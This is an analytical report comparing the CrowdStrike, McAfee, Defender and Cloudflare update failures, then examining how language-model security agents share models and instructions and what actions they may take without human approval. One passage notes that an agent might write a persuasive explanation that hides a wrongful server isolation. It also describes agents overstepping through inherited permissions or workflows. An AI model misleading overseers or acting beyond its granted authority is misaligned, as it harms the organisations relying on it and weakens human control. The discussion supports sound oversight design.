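The US Department of Transportation investigated how Delta had treated its passengers, but the inquiry did not settle why the airline's computers took so long to recover. The department closed the case without a penalty in November 2025 and disclosed the decision only on 15 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* (2026). It found that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage and disabilities. Under President Trump,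 the department had also been rolling back consumer protections and had waived fines against other airlines, so the lack of a penalty is only weak evidence that Delta treated its customers well.

### Disruption in hospitals

Researchers writing in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open* in 2025 tried to measure the disruption to American hospitals from outside. They regularly probed hospitals' internet-facing systems and the connections through which hospitals exchange medical records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. If a service stopped answering, they could record an outage without waiting for the hospital to report it.

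They found disruption at 759 or more US hospitals. More than a fifth of the outages they observed involved services that patients used directly.

The design does not rely on hospitals to remember or admit problems, but it has limits. Ward computers do not respond to the public internet even when they are working, so the method misses their crashes, which is one reason to treat 759 as a minimum. But a service can also stop responding for an unrelated reason, such as the separate outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in the central United States on 18 July. Probing a network also cannot show whether a patient was harmed or only waited while a nurse used paper.

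Paper records also create work after the computers return. Staff at the hospital group Mass General Brigham then had to hurry to update electronic medical records, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*.

### The $5.4 billion estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of the cost comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against outages. *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. Parametrix judged that the outage had disrupted 124 of these 499 companies and used its own financial model to calculate their losses, which average about $44 million each.

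Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Outage Losses Estimated at a Staggering $5.4B* lists losses of $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for banking and $0.86 billion for airlines, the worst-affected industries. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) gives an average loss of $143 million per airline, which implies that its model covered six airlines. Delta's claim alone is more than half the airline total. Either Delta's claim is high, its loss was exceptional, or the model underestimated what a slow recovery costs. Parametrix published its figures on 24 July, five days after the outage, before the final losses could be known.

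The estimate leaves out public bodies, businesses outside the Fortune 500 and losses at firms whose suppliers stopped working, so the worldwide cost was probably higher. The report does not describe the model in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation. Parametrix also had a commercial interest in the result, since it argued that large companies typically carry too little insurance of this kind.

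Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10 to 20 per cent of the losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, which also models insurance risks, estimated insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. Parametrix's range falls within CyberCube's, but both are wide, which shows how uncertain the cost was even for insurers.

### Stopping a cause and undoing its effects

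CrowdStrike could stop the cause of the outage from one place, with one action. The effects were spread over millions of machines and thousands of organisations, and each layer of them needed a different kind of repair:

| Action | What it achieved | What it left undone |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike withdrew the file | no more hosts received it | crashed hosts stayed down |
| Staff deleted the file from a host | Windows ran again | applications and records could be out of date |
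| Staff corrected the records | the organisation could work normally | cancelled flights and missed appointments |

CrowdStrike rolled back the file 78 minutes after releasing it, but Delta was still cancelling flights days later. Engineers often use the word "rollback" for returning software to an earlier version, which can make an incident sound more reversible than it is. Restoring the earlier version does not undo harm that has already happened, such as a passenger missing a wedding because of a cancelled flight.

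Microsoft has since built a Windows feature, called quick machine recovery, for the case in the second row of the table. If a computer repeatedly fails to start, Windows can open the recovery environment, connect to the network and install a targeted fix from Microsoft. The faulty driver does not run there, so it cannot crash the computer before the fix arrives. Had the feature existed in July 2024, Microsoft could have used it to delete channel file 291 from such machines, and many would have recovered without a technician.

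CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates* described Microsoft's mid-2025 plan to offer the feature on all Windows 11 24H2 computers and turn it on by default for the Home edition. But Falcon's customers are mostly organisations, whose administrators would decide how to use it. The feature needs a working network connection, and somebody first has to identify the fault and write a repair that is safe for every affected machine. Because the repair goes out centrally to many computers, Microsoft has to test it and release it in stages, even while customers are pressing for it.

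## What makes a security-software failure correlated, and is this one typical?

Security-software failures can become correlated when one faulty update reaches many machines before anyone notices the mistake. An airline can repair a few broken servers overnight without cancelling a flight, but in July 2024 Delta's staff had to reset 40,000 after one faulty CrowdStrike file disrupted the company's systems. Other security companies have caused similar failures, before and since, with small routine updates. The CrowdStrike outage was typical in how it spread, but it was unusually broad and slow to repair. Falcon itself malfunctioned, whereas some other products have caused trouble while running as designed, by flagging a harmless file as malicious.

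### One average, two kinds of risk

Failures are independent if one does not make another more likely. When a disk wears out in a Boston office, the disks in a Johannesburg bank are no more likely to fail. In a common-cause failure, a single event stops many systems, as when a flood reaches every server in a basement.

Suppose that each of 8.5 million hosts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day. The probability is invented, and the number of hosts is Microsoft's estimate for July 2024. An average of 850 hosts fail per day, whether they fail independently or one shared cause stops them all together. What differs is how far a single day can depart from the average, which statisticians measure with the standard deviation. For *N* hosts and a daily probability *p*, it is:

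```
independent failures:  √(N × p × (1 - p))  = about 29
one shared cause:      N × √(p × (1 - p))  = about 85,000
```

| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average per day | 850 | 850 |
| An ordinary day | 790 to 910 | none |
| The worst day in about 27 years | fewer than 1,000 | 8.5 million |

When failures share a cause, a long period without one is weak evidence that a fleet is safe. A fleet exposed to this one event has a 69 per cent chance of going ten years without it.

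Real fleets face both kinds of risk. If 99 per cent of each host's risk comes from local faults and only 1 per cent from a cause that stops the whole fleet, the standard deviation is still about 8,500, nearly 300 times the figure for independent failures. Technicians in any one office would see almost only local faults, so their repair records would not show the shared risk.

### Why spare machines stop helping

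A company might have 1,000 of these hosts and three spare computers. If failures are independent, one host fails every ten days on average, and more than three fail on the same day about once in 700 years, so three spares and one technician are plenty. If the failures share a cause, all 1,000 hosts fail on the same day, along with any spare that is switched on and running the same software. Spares that are switched off survive, but each can replace only one host.

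Backup servers have the same weakness. A hospital might keep its patient records on two servers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, so that one can take over from the other. The chance of losing both on the same day is 1 in 100 million if they fail independently, but 1 in 10,000 if a shared cause always stops both, which is the same risk as having a single server. The hospital would be better protected if the backup ran a different security product or received its updates a day later.

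When a shared cause disables many machines, local repair teams still have to fix each one, but their queue grows from one host to a thousand. They also can't easily borrow help, because other companies need their own technicians and everyone is calling the same supplier. When a faulty update from the antivirus company McAfee disabled customers' computers on 21 April 2010, McAfee's main support forum went down under the traffic (Krebs on Security, 2010).

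### Five conditions behind the July outage

These conditions were present on 19 July 2024:

- **Shared component:** every host at risk ran a Falcon sensor with the same defect.
- **Shared trigger:** the same new rule activated the defect on all of them.
- **Near-simultaneous delivery:** the rule reached them within 78 minutes.
- **High privilege:** the defect was in a kernel driver, so it stopped Windows.
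- **No automatic local recovery:** many hosts could not restore themselves after the crash.

The correlated failures required both a defective sensor component and a rule that triggered the defect. The component did no harm until the rule took effect, and the rule did nothing to Macs, which lacked the component.

The hosts crashed at nearly the same time because the update reached them so quickly. A staged rollout would have spared most of them, although the shared cause would have remained.

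Privilege and the lack of automatic recovery made the failures more damaging but did not make them correlated. If only the sensor had crashed, or if each computer had repaired itself within a minute, the same hosts would have failed at the same time with far less disruption. Slow recovery can, however, make separate outages overlap. A machine that fails at nine and another that fails at eleven are both down at noon if neither has been repaired.

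### Two products that judged wrongly

McAfee sent its business customers a new file of virus definitions every day. The file for 21 April 2010, DAT 5958, came out at 13:00 UTC. It was supposed to detect a minor virus, W32/Wecorl.a, but it also matched svchost.exe, a Windows program that runs many of the system's background services. McAfee's VirusScan Enterprise quarantined svchost.exe and sometimes deleted it. According to IT World Canada's *The McAfee update mess explained*, the affected computers then restarted repeatedly, and most lost their network connection.

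Exposure depended on narrower conditions than in July 2024. McAfee confirmed the problem only on Windows XP Service Pack 3 with VirusScan 8.7, although customers reported scattered failures on other versions of Windows. VirusScan also had to be set to scan running processes. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) describes this setting as off by default, but Centrality, a British network-support firm, told IT World Canada that upgrading McAfee's management software usually left it on. Two companies with the same product could therefore fare differently if one had upgraded the management software and the other had installed it afresh.

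Companies used that management software, ePolicy Orchestrator, to distribute updates to their own computers, often as soon as the updates arrived, and this helped the faulty file spread. The software could not distribute the repair to machines that had lost their network connection, as *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) pointed out that day. McAfee had withdrawn the file from its download servers for businesses by 13:56 New York time, just under five hours after releasing it. But copies were already on other servers and McAfee had no quick way to recall them, according to *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), an IT worker's account of a briefing by a McAfee engineer.

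McAfee's own estimates of the damage sound small. AFP's *McAfee: rogue anti-virus slipped quality controls* (2010) gives an initial figure of less than half of one per cent of its consumer base and business accounts worldwide. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* (2010) gives less than 1 per cent of enterprise customers. Both are percentages of customers, and one customer can own many computers. A security expert told Dark Reading that a Swedish telephone company had reported 17,000 disabled machines, and Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* cites US reports of 50,000 at one multinational. Microsoft's "less than one per cent" in 2024 was misleading for a similar reason.

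McAfee had tested the file, but not on this combination of Windows and VirusScan. The company blamed a recent change to its test environment. According to Jason, an engineer had altered that environment to match a government customer's computers, and nobody had changed it back.

McAfee released a corrected definition file, DAT 5959, the same day, but restoring the missing Windows program took a separate step. The company's instructions, reproduced in 6abc's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010), were to carry a repair tool to each computer on a USB stick or similar device, run it and restart the machine. If the tool would not run normally, customers had to start the computer in safe mode. Bruneau passed on a reader's remote method, but it worked only on machines that still had svchost.exe.

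#### Defender's missing shortcuts

Microsoft made a similar mistake in January 2023. Its Defender security software has an optional rule that stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions. Customers can set the rule to block these calls or, in what Microsoft calls audit mode, only to record them.

On 13 January, Microsoft released detection data that made the rule match ordinary Windows shortcuts, the small files that open a program from the desktop, taskbar or Start menu. Defender deleted the shortcuts, so people could no longer open their programs in the usual way, although the programs were still installed. The problem began at 08:51 UTC, according to Microsoft's notice to administrators, reposted by AppRiver (2023). Four successive versions of the data contained the faulty logic, and Microsoft released a corrected version at 18:03, just over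 nine hours after the problem began.

The correction prevented further deletions but did not restore the lost shortcuts. Microsoft published a script that could recreate shortcuts for a "significant sub-set" of the affected applications (Woodgate, 2023, *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*). The script had reached version 5.0 by 23 January. Administrators could run it centrally on many computers, which was much easier than McAfee's repair because the machines still worked.

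Customers who had the rule in audit mode lost no shortcuts. Their copies of Defender received the same faulty data and presumably matched the same shortcuts, but audit mode prevented them from acting on the matches. The error was therefore almost harmless for these customers, even though it was just as correlated as it was for everyone else.

### A file that stopped Cloudflare's network

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management system uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, or automated program, and website owners can use the score to block bots. The model depends on a feature file that lists the traits it should consider. Cloudflare refreshes this file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network because, like CrowdStrike, it wants to keep up with attackers who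 change their methods quickly.

At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's engineers changed the permissions on a database. This made more of the database visible to the query that generated the feature file. The query had never specified which part to read, so it began returning duplicate entries (Cloudflare, 2025). The proxy, the software that directs traffic through the network, had reserved memory for up to 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit. Cloudflare's summary describes the file as having doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to go from about 60 to over 200.

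Unlike CrowdStrike's driver, the newer version of Cloudflare's proxy did check the limit. But the programmers had not written code to continue after detecting an error, so the proxy treated it as fatal, and visitors to many websites saw an error page. Keeping the previous file would probably have avoided this.

The engineers were introducing the permissions change to one part of the database cluster at a time. This did not limit the outage, because any part could generate the file for the entire network. Every five minutes, Cloudflare's machines received a good file or a bad one, depending on which part had generated it. The network failed, recovered and failed again, and the engineers suspected an attack. Their status page, which ran on another company's systems, happened to go down as well.

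Cloudflare's report gives both 11:20 and 11:28 as the time when customers first saw errors. An automated test detected a problem at 11:31, but the engineers did not stop distributing the bad file until 14:24. They replaced it with an earlier version and restarted the proxy. Traffic was mostly normal by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare could make the repair centrally because it ran the machines itself. CrowdStrike found its fault faster but had to leave much of the repair to customers.

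The same faulty file caused a different failure on an older version of the proxy, which some customers were still using. Unlike the newer version, it kept running, but it gave every request a bot score of zero. According to Cloudflare, websites that blocked bots would have turned away many human visitors.

### How typical was July 2024?

| Condition | CrowdStrike, 2024 | McAfee, 2010 | Defender, 2023 | Cloudflare, 2025 |
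|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared component | sensor 7.11 or later | VirusScan 8.7 on Windows XP SP3 | Defender with one rule set to block | proxy with the bot module |
| Shared trigger | channel file 291 | DAT 5958 | four versions of detection data | oversized feature file |
| Fast delivery | all connected hosts, 78 minutes | automatic updates, within hours | automatic updates, within hours | whole network, every five minutes |
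| High privilege | could stop Windows | could remove a Windows system file | could delete shortcuts | could stop customers' web traffic |
| Automatic local recovery | only for some hosts | almost none | none for deleted shortcuts | only when a good file arrived |

All four failures had the three conditions that cause correlation. Each company used a fast channel to send information about new threats, and each sent a faulty file that many machines treated the same way. None of the files was a new version of the product. The July 2024 outage was typical in this respect.

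The reason for fast updates had hardly changed since 2010, when John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT World Canada that antivirus companies had "turned the knob toward faster updates" to match the pace of new malware. He also said that businesses used to test antivirus updates routinely before distributing them, but that the practice had faded about five years earlier.

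McAfee's customers could choose to test updates. One reader of Bruneau's post kept a group of computers that received each update first. Jason recommended the same method and noted that many organisations on the American west coast had escaped because the file came out before their working day began. Failures are less correlated when customers update at different times, even if they don't coordinate. Falcon's customers apparently had no such choice over Rapid Response Content in July 2024, which made their exposure more uniform than that of McAfee's customers in 2010.

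Falcon's faulty rule also didn't depend on an unusual setting. It could crash any supported version of Windows running a recent sensor, whereas differences between customers protected many users of VirusScan and Defender. Besides this wide exposure, the CrowdStrike crash often required repair by hand. McAfee's failure was about as bad for each affected computer but reached a narrower group. Cloudflare's disrupted many websites, but for hours rather than days. Defender's deleted files that people could mostly recreate with a script. The July 2024 outage was therefore a familiar kind of accident, but with nearly every condition at its worst.

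Well-known failures are a poor guide to how often such accidents happen, since a bad update that annoys a few hundred people seldom makes the news. Jason, a McAfee customer, thought his organisation had suffered one serious failure from an update in about four years. With daily updates, that is roughly one update in 1,500, but the figure rests on his recollection alone. Both kinds of failure also occurred earlier. eWeek's *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos* describes customers who needed a tool to recover from an older McAfee update, and a Trend Micro file that could use all of a computer's processing power. ThousandEyes noted that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, less than three weeks after the one in November.

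### Which failure would an agent's mistake resemble?

A language-model security agent can stop working, for instance if the company that hosts its model has an outage. Alerts would then go uninvestigated at every organisation that relies on the service, just as websites became unreachable when Cloudflare's proxy stopped. An agent can also cause harm while every part of the system is working. It might wrongly conclude from an alert that an intruder controls a healthy server and send a valid command to isolate it, which the network equipment would carry out.

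That is much closer to what happened with McAfee and Defender. Software that breaks leaves different evidence and needs different repairs than software that judges wrongly.

A wrong judgement is less conspicuous than a crash and can look like a success, because the product records that it found a threat and dealt with it. Bruneau quotes a VirusScan message reporting that svchost.exe "contains the W32/Wecorl.a Virus", which is what an administrator would expect to read after a real infection. An agent might also write a persuasive explanation of why it disconnected a server, which could make the mistake harder to spot.

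The two problems also need different tests. CrowdStrike can test whether a rule crashes the sensor without knowing what its customers' programs do. To test whether a rule wrongly blocks something, it needs examples of harmless activity like that of its customers. McAfee lacked such an example for one common version of Windows. Organisations' networks vary even more than their operating systems do, so a company testing agents would need harmless examples from many networks. For instance, a backup job that copies thousands of files at night can look much like data theft.

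Removing the cause may be enough to recover from a crash, but after a security product makes a wrong judgement, somebody must also restore what it removed, as with McAfee and Defender. Similarly, correcting an agent's model or instructions would stop new mistakes but would not reconnect the servers it had already isolated.

The two cases also suggest that limiting what a product may do can be as useful as improving its judgement. *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, attributes the harm to VirusScan's attempt to clean the file. Pescatore thought the program should have warned someone before removing such an important part of Windows. Jason reported that McAfee planned to keep a list of critical system files to prevent a recurrence. An organisation could similarly let an agent isolate laptops but require a person's approval before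 it disconnects the server that holds patient records.

An antivirus definition file gives the same answer about a given Windows program on every computer. A language model may receive different alerts and background information at each organisation, and it may not give the same answer twice. Sharing the same software is therefore weaker evidence that agents will make the same mistakes than it was for VirusScan, and the only way to learn how often their errors coincide is to measure it.

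#### When writers call the update an agent

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) blur the difference between the Falcon update and an AI agent in *Who Governs the Machine?*, which proposes rules for the accounts, digital keys and other identities that software uses to access systems. (Andrew Kurtz is not the Kurtz who runs CrowdStrike.) In the abstract, they attribute losses of $5.4 billion to $10 billion in the 2024 outage to "a single ungoverned automated agent", which they call a software update agent in the introduction.

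Part of the confusion may come from the word "agent". Technicians have long used it for a program installed on a computer to carry out work for a central system, and CrowdStrike uses it this way for the Falcon sensor in one passage of its root cause analysis. But Kurtz and Krawiecka include the outage in an argument about AI agents that choose their own actions, which the sensor did not do.

The mistake points to the wrong remedy. Stricter control of digital identities can stop an impostor from sending commands or limit what a stolen account can do. But on 19 July 2024, the sensors received a genuine file from CrowdStrike, which was entitled to send it, so even a perfect identity check would have let it through.

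## What do language-model security agents share, and what are they allowed to do?

Agents from the same vendor usually share a model, instructions, tools and servers, even when they work for different customers. They generally don't share memory of earlier cases between customers. Depending on the product and the customer's settings, some agents are only allowed to sort alerts, while others can cut a computer off from the network without human approval.

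### One investigation, step by step

An agent combines a language model with ordinary software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and returns the results, and a scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. The model plans a step, the harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to plan the next step.

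Suppose a hospital's security software reports a password spray, an attack in which someone tries a few common passwords on many accounts. An agent might handle the alert like this:

1. The alert starts the agent. The harness gives the model the alert, the vendor's instructions, a list of tools and any relevant notes from earlier cases.
2. The model writes a query for the sign-in logs, and the harness runs it. The logs show that one outside address tried 300 accounts in ten minutes and got into one of them, which belongs to a nurse.
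3. The model asks what the nurse's account did next. It opened her mailbox and signed in to a laptop.
4. The model looks up the outside address in a threat-intelligence database, which lists it as the source of an earlier attack.
5. The model gives its verdict, that the attack is real, and explains why.
6. It proposes disabling the nurse's account so that nobody can sign in with it, isolating the laptop by cutting most of its network connections, and blocking the outside address at the firewall.
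7. The harness compares these proposals with the hospital's settings. It carries out the ones the agent may take alone and puts the others in a queue for an analyst.

The verdict could easily be wrong. Perhaps the hospital made everyone change their passwords that morning, and 300 staff phones on the same mobile network kept trying the old ones. Mobile networks often give many customers one shared address, so an attacker may have used this one before. If the nurse had already updated her phone, hers would be the one sign-in that worked. An analyst who had changed her own password that morning might think of this at once, but the model would have to find the password change in the logs or its notes.

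The model only produces text. The harness and the permissions the hospital has given the agent determine whether an action proposed in that text becomes a command. Limits on which responses the agent may carry out can therefore work even when the model's verdict is wrong.

### Which parts do customers have in common?

Each part of an agent has a rough counterpart in Falcon, but none matches exactly.

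| Part of the agent | Nearest counterpart in Falcon | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that training produces | machine-learning models in Sensor Content | customers choose when to install a sensor version, but a vendor can replace a hosted model itself |
| Vendor instructions | rules in Rapid Response Content | instructions are in ordinary language, with no fixed fields for a validator to check |
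| Tools and playbooks | the sensor's functions for blocking and isolating | the model can choose which tools to use and in what order |
| Threat intelligence | rules that describe known attacks | a rule either matches or doesn't, while a model weighs intelligence against other evidence |
| Stored memory | a customer's own settings and exceptions | memory can grow without anyone editing a setting |
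| Hosting service | CrowdStrike's cloud | a sensor can apply its stored rules offline, but an agent cannot investigate without its model |

Both large vendors, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, now have their own security models. NexPanama's *Microsoft celebra Ignite 2026 e impulsa el «ecosistema frontera»* (2026) reports that the agents in Microsoft's new security product, Perception, run on a family of models called MAI-Cyber. CrowdStrike advertises SafeMind, which it built with NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Two hospitals that buy the same product may therefore run on identical model weights.

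CrowdStrike (2026) announced in September that its customers can also run agents on models they already license from OpenAI or Anthropic. This makes those customers less alike, but it also links them to other vendors' customers in ways that a list of security vendors would not show. For example, a bank that uses CrowdStrike with an Anthropic model may depend on the same model weights as an insurer that uses another company's agent.

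The instructions also come partly from the vendor. Microsoft explains in its FAQ on six early Security Copilot agents that some follow the developer's code, while others follow a mix of code and instructions to a language model. The tools are often standard too. A playbook is a prepared sequence of steps for a task, and Microsoft's playbooks use different models for different jobs, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* (2026). Two customers could therefore share the model that sorts alerts but not the one that investigates them, if only one of them uses the investigation playbook.

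Agents also depend on the systems that supply their data. In the same September announcement, CrowdStrike warned that a single dropped field can break a detection without anyone noticing, and that the risk grows when agents act on the data automatically. The company was promoting data connections that it tests and maintains for its customers. These should break less often than connections each customer builds, but a mistake in one could affect everyone who uses it.

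A fault can reach many customers quickly through a change to a hosted model or its instructions. When a vendor edits the instructions on its own servers, the next investigation at every customer can use the new text without a download or a restart. The customer has no file to inspect and may not know about the change. Falcon customers could keep the sensor one or two versions behind. Customers can do the same with an agent only if the vendor keeps the old model and instructions available and lets customers choose them.

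### Does CrowdStrike's shared memory cross between customers?

CrowdStrike's press release ambiguously describes its "shared context layer" as "a persistent memory across every agent, investigation, and tenant". A tenant is a customer's separate area within a cloud service, so the description, read literally, would mean that a bank's past cases could inform an agent at a hospital.

The company's more detailed blog post, published the same day, contradicts that reading. CrowdStrike writes that the layer collects the decisions and corrections made in a customer's environment, and that all of that customer's CrowdStrike agents can use the result, which it calls "unique to that organization". The press release also mentions "one memory of the environment". The memory therefore most likely stays within one organisation, and "every tenant" may refer to companies with several tenants, such as one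 for each subsidiary.

Lessons from one customer can still reach others. CrowdStrike describes a "global loop" in which its agents improve with every incident stopped by Falcon Complete, the team that runs security for customers who pay for the service. If the team mistook a new payroll program for malware at one company and the agents learned from that case, they could repeat the mistake at others. CrowdStrike does not explain how it uses incidents to change the agents, how often it does so, or how it tests the changes.

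Microsoft's agents store feedback from the customer's own staff. In an example from Microsoft, an analyst tells the phishing agent that emails from `hrtools.com` come from the company's training vendor and are safe unless a link leads to malware. This feedback makes the agent better suited to that company and less like agents elsewhere. It can also preserve a local mistake. For example, an attacker who broke into the training vendor's email system would benefit from the exception. Administrators can choose who may give feedback, and can edit or delete what the agent has stored.

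### What can current products do without approval?

Even one company's security products differ in what they are allowed to do. Microsoft's Security Copilot is a line of language-model tools for security staff, while its Defender products also take action automatically.

| Product or function in late 2026 | What it can do alone | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Security Copilot's alert triage agent | close alerts it judges false | any response to a real attack |
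| Perception's investigation agent | reconstruct an attack and recommend responses | high-impact actions |
| Defender's automatic attack disruption | isolate some computers and restrict accounts | ending the isolation early |
| Defender's vulnerability shielding (preview) | restrict vulnerable systems during an attack | the same kind of restriction before an attack |
| CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI | whatever the customer has automated | whatever the customer has reserved for approval |

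#### Microsoft's agents

Microsoft's triage agent would have stopped after step 5 in the hospital example. According to Microsoft's documentation, it starts when a suitable alert arrives, closes the alert if it finds a false alarm, and otherwise leaves the incident open for an analyst. For alerts about accounts and cloud systems, it needs permission only to read security data and manage alerts, so it could not disable the nurse's account.

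Closing an alert is still a form of response authority. If the agent mistakes a real attack for a false alarm and closes the alert, probably nobody will look at it again. This mistake causes no outage, so it could go unnoticed for far longer than a wrongly isolated computer.

Perception became generally available on 17 November 2026. Microsoft (2026) claims that its triage agent can handle about 80 per cent of the alerts in a typical Defender queue. The figure does not measure how often the agent's verdicts are right. A separate investigation agent recommends responses to confirmed attacks, such as containing an account or isolating a device. Security teams "approve critical actions", Microsoft writes, and the customer decides which actions need approval.

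#### Defender's automatic responses

Defender itself has more authority. Since May 2026, a preview feature has let it automatically isolate a computer that it classifies as taken over by an attacker. Microsoft says the isolation ends after a limited time and that staff can lift it earlier. Another feature can restrict accounts whose passwords or other credentials may have been exposed, even before anyone has misused them. Microsoft does not present these features as decisions by a language model, but they show which actions customers already let software take, and an agent's verdict could trigger similar ones.

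Vulnerability shielding comes closer to an AI system with authority of its own. It restricts what a vulnerable machine can do until its owner installs a security fix, for example by limiting its network connections. According to Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026), the "AI-based" feature is on by default and applies controls without approval during an active attack. Clubic's *Microsoft Defender va pouvoir protéger les systèmes vulnérables* (2026) reports that before an attack, an administrator must approve each measure. An agent first simulates the measure's effects using 90 days of the organisation's real activity. The simulation would catch a restriction that breaks a daily backup, but it could miss one that breaks a yearly task, such as preparing tax forms.

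Microsoft has a reasonable argument for acting before a fix is installed. In its own data, 38 per cent of critical flaws from its monthly updates remain unpatched for more than five days (*Vulnerability shielding*, 2026). But because the feature is on by default, some organisations may give it this authority without deciding to.

#### Charlotte AI

Charlotte AI is CrowdStrike's set of language-model tools and agents for Falcon. It can assess alerts and pass its verdicts to Falcon Fusion, which runs automated workflows. CrowdStrike's Cristian Rodriguez told Security Boulevard (*CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency*, 2025) that this speeds up responses such as isolating compromised systems. He also said it saves security teams up to 40 hours a week, a figure for which he is the only source.

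Under this arrangement, an agent's verdict can trigger actions that the agent has no permission to take itself. For example, a customer might create a workflow that isolates a computer whenever Charlotte AI classifies an alert as a real attack. The agent doesn't need permission to isolate the computer, because the workflow has it. A customer who checked only the agent's permissions would underestimate what it can cause to happen.

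CrowdStrike calls its approach "bounded autonomy", meaning that users choose what to automate, when and under which conditions. In promoting its alert triage, it also says that analysts "retain control over final decisions". But in its September press release, CrowdStrike (2026) writes that customers set each workflow anywhere from human approval to "fully autonomous execution". If a customer chooses full autonomy, analysts control the rules in advance but not each decision. The number of customers who do so would reveal more about the risk than the list of available settings, but CrowdStrike has not published it.

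The speed of attacks creates pressure to choose autonomy. CrowdStrike reports that intruders take 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. An analyst on duty could approve a machine's isolation within 29 minutes, but hardly within 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells automated defence, so it has an interest in reporting fast attacks, but even a much slower attack could succeed on a night when nobody is on duty.

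### Kernel privilege compared with administrative authority

An agent that runs outside the kernel cannot crash Windows with a bad memory read the way Falcon's driver did. It could cause a crash only indirectly, for instance by writing a rule that a kernel driver then misread. Microsoft's Perception includes an agent that writes detection rules, but Microsoft describes it as working with tables and data from several vendors, which suggests that its rules search collected records and are not meant for a driver.

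Kernel code has almost complete power over the computer it runs on, but a kernel fault has to occur on each of 500 computers to stop them all. An agent with much less power over any single machine could still stop all 500 with one command if the machines depend on the same account or network connection. Windows would not normally block the command, because it is a valid instruction from an authorised user.

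Agents can also combine such commands. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) notes that agents carry out sequences of actions across several systems "while no single human explicitly approves each step". An agent might disable an account, see a burst of failed sign-ins from the programs that had been using it, and take the failures as further evidence of an attack.

#### One account, 500 servers

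A service account is one that programs, rather than people, use to sign in. Suppose a retailer has 500 servers that all use one service account to reach its stock database. The retailer adds a nightly backup job that copies far more data than usual. An agent concludes that someone has stolen the account's password and disables the account.

The servers keep running, and they may not even lose the database at once. If each sign-in lasts an hour and the servers renew theirs at different times, about eight servers lose access every minute. After *t* minutes, up to an hour, the number without access is:

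```
500 × t / 60
```

That makes 100 servers after 12 minutes, 250 after half an hour and all 500 after an hour. The first failures would look like scattered faults in the shops' software, so technicians might restart the servers. A restarted server would lose access immediately because it has to sign in again. Enabling the account again takes one command, but undoing the effects of disabling it on orders and stock records may take much longer.

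Accounts like this are rare, but they can account for most of the expected harm. Say an agent disables 100 accounts a year, of which 99 belong to individual employees and one is a service account used by 500 servers. It is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and a locked-out employee counts as much as one lost server. The expected losses per year are:

```
employees' accounts:  99 × 0.01 × 1    = 0.99
service account:       1 × 0.01 × 500  = 5.00
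```

One action in 100 causes about 83 per cent of the expected harm. If the retailer requires approval only for that action, and the approver catches the mistake, the retailer avoids most of the harm and keeps 99 per cent of the responses automatic. The numbers are invented, but an organisation could make the same estimate from a list of which systems use each account. Waiting for approval is also risky, because a thief who really had stolen this password could use it against 500 servers in the meantime.

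### Limits on critical systems

Microsoft introduced selective response actions in preview in May 2026 to limit what Defender may do to an organisation's most important machines. They are meant especially for what Microsoft calls Tier-0 systems, such as domain controllers, which control access to everything else. A domain controller checks passwords for a Windows network, so if Defender isolated it, employees throughout the company could have trouble signing in.

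An organisation sets the limits when it installs Defender on a machine. It can forbid isolation, remote command sessions and automated investigation while still allowing antivirus scans, according to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's *Restrict response actions on high-value assets (preview)*. Defender still detects attacks on the machine and raises alerts. It also blocks forbidden actions requested by other programs, so an agent that tried to isolate the domain controller through Defender would get an error message.

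Nobody can change these limits remotely. Staff have to remove the machine from Defender and enrol it again with new settings. So an intruder who steals an administrator's account, or an agent that has reached the wrong conclusion, cannot quickly lift the limits. The same rule could delay staff who want to isolate the machine during a real attack.

Selective response actions would not have helped the retailer. They restrict only what Defender can do to a device, and the agent disabled an account. All 500 servers would have lost access to the database even with the strictest settings. The retailer would have needed a separate limit on the agent's power over accounts, such as denying it permission to disable service accounts.

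The account an agent uses can determine whether such a limit exists. Microsoft recommends creating a new identity for its triage agent with only the permissions it needs. But customers may instead connect an existing user account, and the agent then inherits everything that account can do, according to Microsoft. If an administrator connected a powerful account, the agent would have far more access than its task requires.

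Defender's automatic isolation has a narrower default. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview*, a technical blog post, quotes Microsoft's documentation as saying it works only on employees' workstations, which excludes servers and domain controllers. The post adds that servers can still be contained, an older action in which other machines refuse a suspect device's traffic. On workstations, the author worries most about a wrongly isolated employee who cannot reach anyone for 90 minutes. Organisations can reduce that problem by letting chosen programs, such as the one staff use to call the help desk, stay connected during isolation.

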